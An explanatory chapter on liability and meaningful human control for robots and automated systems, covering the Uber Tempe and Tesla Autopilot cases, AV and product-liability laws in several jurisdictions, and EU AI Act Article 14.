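Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves, as an earlier group of states did with the Ottawa Convention on landmines. It would not bind the United States or Russia, so it would not directly help someone whose relatives were killed by an American or Russian drone. It might still influence the two countries. According to WGCU, the United States never ratified the landmine treaty but over time stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile.

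## Who pays and who is punished when a civilian robot causes harm

Someone hurt by a robot in peacetime usually has a better chance of compensation than the families of the two medics. The victim can sue at home, the defendant is normally an insured company, and combat immunity doesn't apply. The victim can also win compensation without showing that anyone committed a crime, but getting somebody punished is much harder.

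### What the victim must prove

Most claims rest on one of these grounds:

| Ground | What the victim must prove | How it can fail with a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody who owed her reasonable care didn't take it, and this caused the injury | Everyone took reasonable care, or only the company knows whether it did |
| Defective product | The product was defective, and the defect caused the injury | Good software makes mistakes too, so one mistake doesn't prove a defect |
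| Employer's liability for staff | An employee did something wrong in the course of the job | The software made the mistake, and it isn't an employee |
| No-fault scheme for workers | The injury arose from her work | She isn't an employee, or the scheme pays too little |

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a second sensor costs $200 per delivery robot and removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $500,000 injury. The expected loss is $500, which is more than the sensor costs, so the company should fit it. Courts seldom have such precise numbers, and a company that never measured the risk can't supply *P*.

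American courts recognise three kinds of product defect: a unit that differs from its design, an unsafe design, and inadequate warnings. Every copy of a trained network is the same, so a complaint about a robot's software is usually about its design. In many states the victim must then show that a safer design was feasible, which requires expert witnesses and a lot of the company's data.

An employer pays for harm its employees carelessly cause at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. So if a remote agent carelessly gives a robotaxi bad advice and the car hits someone, the agent's employer is liable. But if the software makes the same mistake on its own, the victim has to show that the company was negligent or the product was defective.

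Victims often depend on insurance to get paid, though it doesn't usually create their right to compensation. Many countries require insurance for cars, and some require employers to carry it.

### Why payment is easier to arrange than blame

A civil court generally needs to find only that a claim is more likely true than not. If the evidence makes it 70% likely that a maker's software caused a crash, the victim wins on that point. A criminal court would have to acquit, because a 30% chance that the software didn't cause the crash leaves reasonable doubt. The civil court can also find that the company as a whole took too little care without deciding which engineer should have noticed the fault.

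A court can divide damages between companies, making one pay a third and another two-thirds, but it can't divide a criminal conviction this way. An insurer can also spread the cost in advance without knowing who will be at fault. If a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis causes 40 injuries a year at an average cost of $300,000, the insurer needs to collect $12 million a year, or $3,000 per car, plus its expenses.

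The parties can also settle without anyone admitting fault. This suits a victim who needs money for hospital bills, but a private settlement may leave the public with no explanation of what went wrong.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the federal safety board that investigated the crash.

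The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to supervise it. The system had been driving for 19 minutes. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't account for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did | What Vasquez did |
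|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, then predicted that it would stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object and planned to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and held back from braking for one second | Looked up at about this time |
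| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Began to steer |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been. Although she was walking steadily across the road, it therefore kept treating her as a new object that was probably standing still.

The one-second pause was also deliberate, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert her when the pause began. If braking within the software's limits still couldn't prevent a crash after that second, the car wouldn't brake hard just to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

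The police found that the car could have braked at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 43 miles per hour. Full braking after a lag of a fifth of a second would have cut the impact speed to roughly 15 miles per hour, but the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

Vasquez had more time to react than the software used. She had a clear view of Herzberg from 107 metres away, 5.6 seconds before the impact. If she had taken 2.7 seconds to start braking, the average takeover time in experiments, the car would have travelled 53 metres before braking and another 28 while stopping, even at a gentler deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. It would have stopped about 26 metres short of Herzberg. The NTSB likewise concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or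 made it less severe.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards where she had put it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, calls the car a level 3 vehicle and asks whether anybody could respond instantly in her situation. But level 3 users may look away until the car alerts them to take over, and Uber had told its operators to watch the road throughout and keep their hands just above the wheel.

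#### What the board found about Uber

The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

Uber originally put two people in each test car. In autumn 2017 it cut this to one, which let it run more cars, and gave the remaining operator both jobs. A camera recorded her face, but managers rarely checked the recordings unless somebody reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone ever reviewed hers. Uber had no safety division, but it knew that operators used their phones, because in less than a year it had caught 18 of them, retrained nine and dismissed nine.

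Two other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The median next to the crash site had brickwork that looked like a path, although there were signs against crossing there. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time, and let the Volvo's emergency braking work. It also changed the software to keep an object's history and account for jaywalkers. In Uber's own simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. This makes it hard to argue that the harm was beyond anyone's control.

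#### Who paid and who was punished

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after her death, Fortune (2019) reports. The criminal case took more than five years. The local prosecutor passed the file to another county because the office had worked with Uber. Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed it, wrote on 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud and Snow, 2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

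A prosecutor could point to a video of Vasquez looking away from the road, but Uber's failings were spread over many decisions, such as the move to one operator and the braking rule. In many American states, a prosecutor can convict a company of a serious crime only by tracing the crime to senior managers. The safety board's report couldn't hold Uber to blame either, because the board's job is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Federal law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

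Vasquez was the only person convicted, although the board traced her long distraction partly to the company's poor safety culture. She is therefore at least partly an example of the moral crumple zone.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and looked for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to the Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

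McGee settled with the victims. Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that the car was defective and that Tesla had misled drivers about what Autopilot could do. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) describes a promotional video in which Tesla used a caption to tell viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. The video later turned out to be staged. Tesla blamed McGee alone, saying he had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

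On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). The figures for Tesla's share in Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) imply that the jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million.

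| | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

The 33% applies only to compensation. Punitive damages are a penalty for the defendant's own conduct, so Tesla would pay all of them.

#### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, reports that on 9 November Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash.

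Tesla may also win a reduction without winning the appeal outright. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation awarded against the company itself, which would make them about $128 million and the total $170 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support this limit as a fallback, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court instead tripled the full $129 million in losses, the $200 million in punitive damages would be well within the limit. Tesla also argued that the Constitution bars punitive damages greater than the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

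Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to any punitive award because the jury found the driver, McGee, mainly responsible. But the jury's percentages divide responsibility for one crash, while a penalty depends on how badly the defendant behaved. McGee was careless on one evening, whereas any misleading claims by Tesla would have misled all its customers and could cause other crashes. A better objection is that Tesla's conduct wasn't bad enough to punish, since the company had warned drivers to stay attentive. It seems fair to let a jury decide whether those warnings outweighed the advertising.

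Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce also back Tesla. The plaintiffs' lawyers' association replies that such awards encourage companies to build safer products and don't hurt innovation (Curley 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). A large penalty probably both makes driver-assistance systems more expensive to sell and gives their makers a reason to monitor the driver better and advertise more modestly.

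### Laws for driverless cars

Both crashes involved a person whose job was to watch the road. Newer laws try to settle in advance who is responsible when nobody has that job.

#### Great Britain

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle needs government authorisation before anyone can use it as a self-driving vehicle. It must be able to travel safely and legally while nobody monitors it "with a view to immediate driving intervention", according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. McGee's Tesla and the Uber car would both fail that test because they needed somebody to watch the road.

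In an authorised car, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the system drives, that person commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. The protection ends if the car signals the person to take over and they don't respond within the time allowed. The user-in-charge still has the duties that don't depend on steering, such as having insurance.

Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers for how the vehicle drives. A vehicle that travels with no user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi, also needs a licensed operator to oversee it. The law firm SHMA says the authorised company is primarily responsible for the driving offences from which the user is immune. In practice, this mostly means that the government can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, not that a court convicts it of dangerous driving.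 However, the Act makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if somebody dies.

The victim doesn't have to wait for any of this. Under a 2018 Act, the car's insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the government will also be able to order companies that break the rules to put things right for other road users, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance". A company might therefore have to make amends if its robotaxi blocks a street for an hour, even if nobody is hurt.

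The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. The government aims to implement it fully in 2027, according to Carrilho on the website Net Zero Compare.

#### Germany

German law places liability first on the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner. Since 1909 the keeper has, with few exceptions, had to pay for harm the car causes in operation, even without proof of fault. Somebody hit by a driverless car can therefore claim from the keeper's insurer much as if a person had been driving. For automated driving, the Road Traffic Act raises the limit on this liability for death and injury from €5 million to €10 million per accident.

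German law still treats the person who switches on the system in a level 3 car as the driver. She may turn away from the road but must take over when the car prompts her or when she obviously should. After a crash, the law presumes she was at fault unless she proves otherwise. She has less protection than a British user-in-charge, but this makes little difference to the victim because the same insurer generally pays.

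Since July 2021 German law has also allowed level 4 vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously. The vehicle's keeper has to insure the supervisor's liability too.

#### California

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because it had no driver. A state law that took effect on 1 July 2026 lets officers send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead. The manufacturer must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours.

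A notice mainly gives the regulator a record of what a company's cars do wrong, which might support a restriction like Waymo's freeway ban. The notice isn't a fine, but such a restriction may be a stronger sanction than one, since a few hundred dollars would matter little to a large company. The notices don't determine who compensates a victim, so victims still have to rely on ordinary negligence and product law.

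An earlier case in California showed that regulators need honest reports. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, and a driverless car operated by Cruise then hit her and dragged her about six metres. Cruise later admitted leaving the dragging out of a report to federal investigators, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 for the false report, not for her injuries.

| Place | Who answers for the driving | Who pays the victim first | Start |
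|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Authorised company, and a licensed operator if there is no user-in-charge | Motor insurer | Full implementation expected in 2027 |
| Germany | Driver at level 3; keeper, technical supervisor and manufacturer at level 4, each with separate duties | Keeper's insurer | Level 4 rules since July 2021 |
| California | Manufacturer, which receives the notice | Whoever is liable under ordinary law, or their insurer | Notices since July 2026 |

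### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) changes what a victim must prove against a manufacturer. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The directive originally applied to products marketed "after 9 December", so neither it nor the old directive covered products marketed on that day. The EU corrected the wording to "after 8 December" in May 2026.

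For a robot sold earlier, the old 1985 directive still applies, even if the robot hurts somebody in 2030. Two identical robot arms on one production line may therefore fall under different rules.

#### Software and updates

The directive treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A company that writes a robot's recognition network can therefore be liable alongside the company that built the robot. A company that builds a robot for its own use, as a robotaxi company may do, can also be liable.

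A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if software, an update or the lack of a safety update within its control caused the defect. A company that can update its robots over the internet therefore remains answerable for their software after selling them.

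One remaining defence resembles Matthias's responsibility gap. A manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at any point while the product was under its control. It can't rely on its own ignorance if someone else could have discovered the defect. A country may abolish this defence for some products if it can justify doing so in the public interest, so a victim there could receive compensation for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

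#### Evidence and presumptions

The victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as a robot's logs, while protecting trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

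The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

How much this helps will depend on how national judges interpret "plausible" and "excessively difficult". A victim who knows only that a robot turned the wrong way may struggle to show that a defect was likely, even with the logs. But she no longer has to explain what happened inside the network, which even its makers may be unable to do.

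#### How Benavides would differ

The directive also divides responsibility differently from the Florida verdict. A manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink when a third party, such as a careless driver, helped cause the harm, though a court may reduce it if the victim was careless. If the Key Largo crash had happened in Europe under these rules and the court had found the car defective, Tesla could have owed the victims all of their compensation instead of 33%, and would have had to seek McGee's share from him. European awards are usually much smaller, though, and the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

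#### The withdrawn proposal

The directive covers companies that make or supply products, not the people who use them carelessly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A victim who blames an operator's negligence must therefore rely on national law, which varies by country.

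### A worker struck by a warehouse robot

Suppose a woman is packing orders when a robot arm swings round and breaks her shoulder. The integrator, the company that installed the arm in the warehouse, had set it to begin stopping when someone came within 1.1 metres. The distance should have been 1.4 metres for the arm's speed, but the integrator had forgotten the margins for sensor error and a person's outstretched arms.

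When a robot injures a worker in most American states, her employer's insurance pays her medical bills and part of her lost wages, whoever was at fault. If she earns $4,000 a month, misses six months and receives two-thirds of her pay, she gets $16,000 of the $24,000 she lost, and nothing for the pain. In exchange, she generally can't sue her employer for negligence.

She can sue other companies for the missing $8,000 and for her pain. The integrator is the obvious defendant, since a competent engineer would have included the margins. The arm's maker would be a better defendant if the arm had taken longer to stop than its manual stated, as would the sensor's maker if the sensor had failed to detect her. If she wins, the employer's insurer can usually reclaim what it paid, so she isn't paid twice for the same wages.

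In Britain, a worker injured by a robot could sue her employer, but she would have to prove negligence, for example that managers had ignored earlier near misses. Employers there must carry insurance for such claims. In Germany, a public accident insurance scheme would pay her, and she could sue her employer only in rare cases, such as deliberate injury.

If the integrator had installed the arm in the EU after the new product rules took effect, it would probably count as a manufacturer, because it had built a new machine from the arm, sensors and software. She could ask for the robot's logs and the calculation behind the 1.1 metres. If the setting broke the Machinery Regulation, the court would presume that the machine was defective. Breaking a voluntary ISO standard wouldn't trigger that presumption.

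The case would change if the employer had raised the arm's speed after installation. A company that substantially modifies a machine outside its maker's control and puts it back into service takes on a manufacturer's liability. The integrator could then argue that 1.1 metres had been enough at the old speed. If both companies had made mistakes, the court could make either of them pay her in full and leave them to divide the cost between themselves.

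### A patient injured in robot-assisted surgery

Suppose a bone-milling robot cuts too deep during a knee replacement and damages a nerve. The surgeon approved the robot's plan beforehand and watched it cut. There are at least three possible mistakes, each with a different defendant:

- The plan was wrong, and a competent surgeon would have noticed. The patient can sue the surgeon for negligence.
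- The plan was right, but a nurse attached a tracking marker loosely, so the robot's map of the bone was a few millimetres out. The hospital is liable for the nurse's carelessness.
- The plan and the marker were right, but the robot strayed from the plan. The patient has a good claim against the maker.

The hospital may also be liable for its own failings, such as poor maintenance or letting an untrained surgeon use the robot. If it employs the surgeon, it normally pays for the surgeon's negligence too. Many American surgeons are independent contractors, so their patients may have to sue the surgeon and the hospital separately.

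A bad result alone proves none of this, because even excellent surgeons sometimes damage nerves. To win a claim against the surgeon, the patient usually needs another surgeon to testify that a competent colleague would have acted differently. The robot's logs matter just as much, because they may record where it cut and what plan it was following. In the EU, the patient could use the new directive to obtain the logs from the maker and might benefit from the directive's presumptions. EU law would give no such help with a claim that the surgeon or the nurse was careless, although the withdrawn proposal might have.

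In the United States, a surgical robot maker's defence against lawsuits depends partly on how the robot reached the market. The Supreme Court has barred most claims about the design of devices that went through the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process. It allows many claims about devices that went through the lighter "clearance" process, as most surgical robots did.

A maker may also argue that it warned the surgeon, who was supposed to warn the patient. That defence did not resolve *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, which the Supreme Court of Washington State decided in 2017. In 2008 a surgeon used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. It was the surgeon's first unsupervised operation of this kind, and Taylor weighed more than the maker advised for a beginner's patient. Taylor suffered serious complications and died four years later.

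A jury found that the maker of a surgical robot had not been negligent, but a court ordered a new trial because the trial judge hadn't told the jury that the maker also had a duty to warn the hospital. The hospital had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it, so it needed to know how much training they required.

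## What human control requires if a person is to be answerable

The surgeon who removed Fred Taylor's prostate controlled every movement of the robot, but had never before used it unsupervised for such an operation. A person at the controls is therefore a weak guarantee of safety. It may also be unfair to make that person answer for the result, for instance if nobody gave her the time or training to do better. People who want a stronger requirement usually call it "meaningful human control", by which they mean that the system responds to relevant human reasons and that others can trace its outcomes to a person who understood the system. The phrase became popular in the debate over autonomous weapons, where it had no agreed meaning.

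### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to explain what such control requires. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people control an action if the process that led to it would have responded to a strong reason against it, and if that process was their own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops him from going outside to help an injured neighbour fails the first test, and someone who acts after brainwashing fails the second. The paper treats a robot as part of the way people act, so it applies similar tests to the people and the robot together.

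Their first condition is **tracking**. The system has to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. Suppose an officer wants to hit a building only if there are no children inside. A weapon tracks that reason if it would attack when there are no children inside and hold off when there are. One successful attack on an empty building doesn't show this, because the weapon might also have attacked with children inside.

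A machine can also get the right answers by tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed very good at telling wolves from huskies in photographs. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures it had learned from. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the mistake. Testers can do better by changing one thing at a time. They could show a drone's recognition software the same lorry with and without a red cross, and then on snow and on grass. Its answer should change when the cross is removed but not when the background changes.

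The second condition, **tracing**, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may fairly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers know that a weapon confuses tractors with tanks, but think its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility, but nobody has told her about the tractors. The tracing condition is then not met, because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

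A person's understanding can come well before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, an operator who can't stop a drone in its last seconds may still be responsible for having launched it.

A system can meet both conditions and still do something terrible. If a commander deliberately uses a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians, and it does what she wanted, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under her control. That is the right result if the purpose is to find out who is answerable, because she plainly is.

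It is harder to decide whose reasons should count. A passenger who is late for a flight may want his robotaxi to run a red light, but the car is still under control if it stops. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the traffic rules set by public authorities should come first for cars. They leave the question open for other robots, so two people can accept the definition and still disagree about whether a particular machine meets it.

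### Approval without control, and control without approval

Suppose software draws a red box round a vehicle and gives an operator four seconds to approve an attack. He has approved the last 200 boxes, and would approve the next one even if it contained a minibus with a similar outline. The tracking condition isn't met, because his approval doesn't make the attack respond to the reason for sparing a minibus. If he doesn't know what the software tends to confuse, or sees the decision as the software's, he doesn't meet the tracing condition either. The officer who chose the four-second limit may meet that condition if she knew how little he could check in that time.

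*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* likewise argues that requiring an operator somewhere in the "kill chain" is too loose, because the operator may have little information, very little time and a display that steers him towards one answer.

A mine with driverless trucks can have better human control even with nobody watching them. An engineer closes the haul road to people, fits gates that stop every truck when opened, and tests what the trucks' sensors miss. She signs the risk assessment, knowing she will have to answer for it. The trucks respond to the most important reason for stopping, that somebody might be on the road, and an investigator can trace the arrangement to her.

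Scholars dispute whether this can work for weapons. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda has argued that commanders keep enough control without such a decision if they follow NATO's targeting procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't have to be close in time or space, but they doubt that a procedure is enough by itself. A commander would have to judge how the software will perform in a particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with it and whether her staff could switch it off in time, and being told to consider these questions doesn't give her the ability to answer them.

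### From conditions to checks

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for:

- The system has an explicit domain that covers where it *ought* to operate as well as where it can.
- The people and the machine have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other's limits. A driver who thinks the car is steering while the car has handed control to him is an example of what goes wrong otherwise.
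- People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Anyone can link what the machine did to particular human decisions, made by people who knew they were responsible for them.

Part of the third property is that a person's responsibility shouldn't exceed her authority, and her authority shouldn't exceed her ability. This ordering is useful for judging blame. A driver who may take the wheel at any time but has lost track of the traffic has more authority than ability. So does a manager who approves software's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates.

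More recent work puts more weight on what people decide beforehand. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, write about software agents that take too many small actions for anyone to review. In their example, an agent manages a professor's diary. Each meeting it declines is a reasonable one to decline, but over a week it turns away mostly students, which she would never have wanted. Baum, Kiener and colleagues propose that the professor write down the agent's purposes, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must ask her, then inspect the pattern of its choices and revise the instructions.

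Robots can go wrong in the same way. Suppose each car in a robotaxi fleet drives past a primary school because this saves 40 seconds, and 600 cars do it every morning. No remote agent would notice, because none of the cars would trigger a request for help. Somebody would have to look at a week of routes to see the pattern.

In practice, these ideas come down to about seven checks:

1. **Operating domain.** Somebody has written down where and for what the robot may act by itself, and the robot can detect when it is about to leave those conditions.
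2. **Area and duration.** The robot stops acting after a set distance or time, so that the facts can't change too much after the last human decision.
3. **Authority.** At each stage, from design to use, a named person has the power to decide and the ability to decide well.
4. **Refusal.** Anybody who has to approve something has enough time, and enough information from outside the machine, to say no.
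5. **Stop or fallback.** The robot can reach a safe state when somebody stops it or when it can't continue.
6. **Records.** An investigator can reconstruct what the robot detected and what people decided.
7. **Withdrawal.** Somebody can take every robot of that kind out of use and will hear about the mistakes that would justify it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that designers can change the surroundings instead of the robot, which can make a check easier to pass. For example, a car that handles cyclists badly may be acceptable in a lane that cyclists can't enter.

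### Two machines against the checks

The table applies the checks to a robotaxi that requests remote advice and to a drone that homes on a target its operator marked before the link failed. The robotaxi case is based mainly on what is known about Waymo. The name after each result shows who should answer if the check fails.

| Check | Robotaxi asking for advice | Homing drone without a link |
|---|---|---|
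| Operating domain | Passes on most streets, failed at freeway closures: company | Passes if the army tested the software in similar conditions: commander, or a maker that hid the limits |
| Area and duration | Passes, because each answer concerns one scene: company | Passes if lock-on comes late: operator, or the commander who ordered an early one |
| Authority | Passes if the company defines who decides what: managers | Passes, because the operator marks the target: commander |
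| Refusal | Depends on the agent's view and workload: agent or managers | Passes before lock-on, fails after it: operator, for the decision to lock on |
| Stop or fallback | Passes for passengers, failed for other traffic in the San Francisco power cut: company | Fails if the drone may pick a substitute target: whoever chose that setting |
| Records | Passes if the logs are complete and the company hands them over: company | Often fails, because the drone destroys itself: defence ministry |
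| Withdrawal | Passes, as the freeway ban showed: company and regulator | Passes only if units report mistakes: senior command |

#### The robotaxi and the school bus

A Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. The car could probably respond to the right reason, since it might have waited if the information had been correct. Tracking failed at the point where the car relied on the agent.

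If she had a clear picture of the stop sign and replied carelessly, she should answer for that. If she had a blurred picture and a queue of other cars, she had more authority than she could use well, and the managers who arranged her work should answer instead. In either case, the engineers have something to explain, because one wrong reply seems to have been enough to send the car past the bus. A written rule could make the car wait for a stopped school bus whatever anyone advises, though this would sometimes delay a passenger by a minute.

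The outcome is easiest to trace to the company, which chose the streets, wrote the software, trained the agents and can change all of them. But the tracing condition has to be met by a person. If every manager thinks another department checks the advice, the company can pay a fine even though nobody in it meets the condition.

#### The drone after lock-on

A homing drone that loses its link keeps tracking the reason its operator had when he marked a truck as the target, but it can't track a reason that arises afterwards, such as a bus pulling up beside the truck. How much this matters depends on how long the drone flies alone. The Lupynis drone flies alone for 18 seconds, in which somebody can walk 27 metres. If its operator could keep the link until the last 200 metres, it would fly alone for about 7 seconds, in which the same person could walk 11 metres.

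The operator can therefore meet the tracing condition for the whole flight if he knows how far people could move, has looked at the surroundings and accepts responsibility for the attack. This gives him nearly as much control on an empty road as he would have over a shell. But it is far from enough in a busy street, and whoever approved an attack there should answer for it.

The drone's fallback when it loses its target is more troubling. Suppose smoke hides the truck after lock-on. The drone could dive into a field the operator had marked as empty, or it could search for another truck. If it searches, the software picks a target no person has seen, so the weapon has become autonomous. An officer may have chosen the search option in a settings menu months earlier, and the operator may not know about it. In that case, the officer should answer for the strike on the second truck.

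The drone's records usually burn with it, and nobody receives its last pictures because the link is broken. The control station can at least save what the operator saw and marked. If an army doesn't require this, it is hard to convict a reckless operator or clear a careful one.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written some of these checks into law. European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight as amended in July 2026. The provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The people who do so must be able to:

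- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse what it produces
- stop it in a safe state.

The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, but two competent people must confirm an identification by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't apply to police or border work where the law treats it as disproportionate.

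Article 14 covers refusal and stopping fairly well, along with the technical half of tracing. It is weaker on the moral half, because an overseer can understand a system's limits without realising that she will have to answer for what it does. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides the work of reducing automation bias between the companies that provide a system and those that use it. The provider has to enable awareness of the bias, but an overseer who can define automation bias might still approve the 201st red box.

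#### Which robots it reaches

The article will apply to fewer robots than its wording suggests, and it doesn't apply to any yet. The general start date had been 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the article's start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under certain safety laws.

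| Robot | Does Article 14 apply directly? |
|---|---|
| Surgical robot with AI | Yes, from 2 August 2028, if it counts as high-risk under medical device law |
| Patrol robot that identifies faces at a distance | Yes, from 2 December 2027, for that function |
| Factory or warehouse robot | Not as machinery, since the 2026 amendment |
| Robotaxi | Not as a vehicle; vehicle safety law applies instead |
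| Military drone | No |

The Act excludes systems that people use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The rule therefore doesn't apply to the homing drone, even though the drone fails more of the checks than the robotaxi does. If the drone's maker sold the same recognition software to a civilian rescue service, the exclusion wouldn't cover that use.

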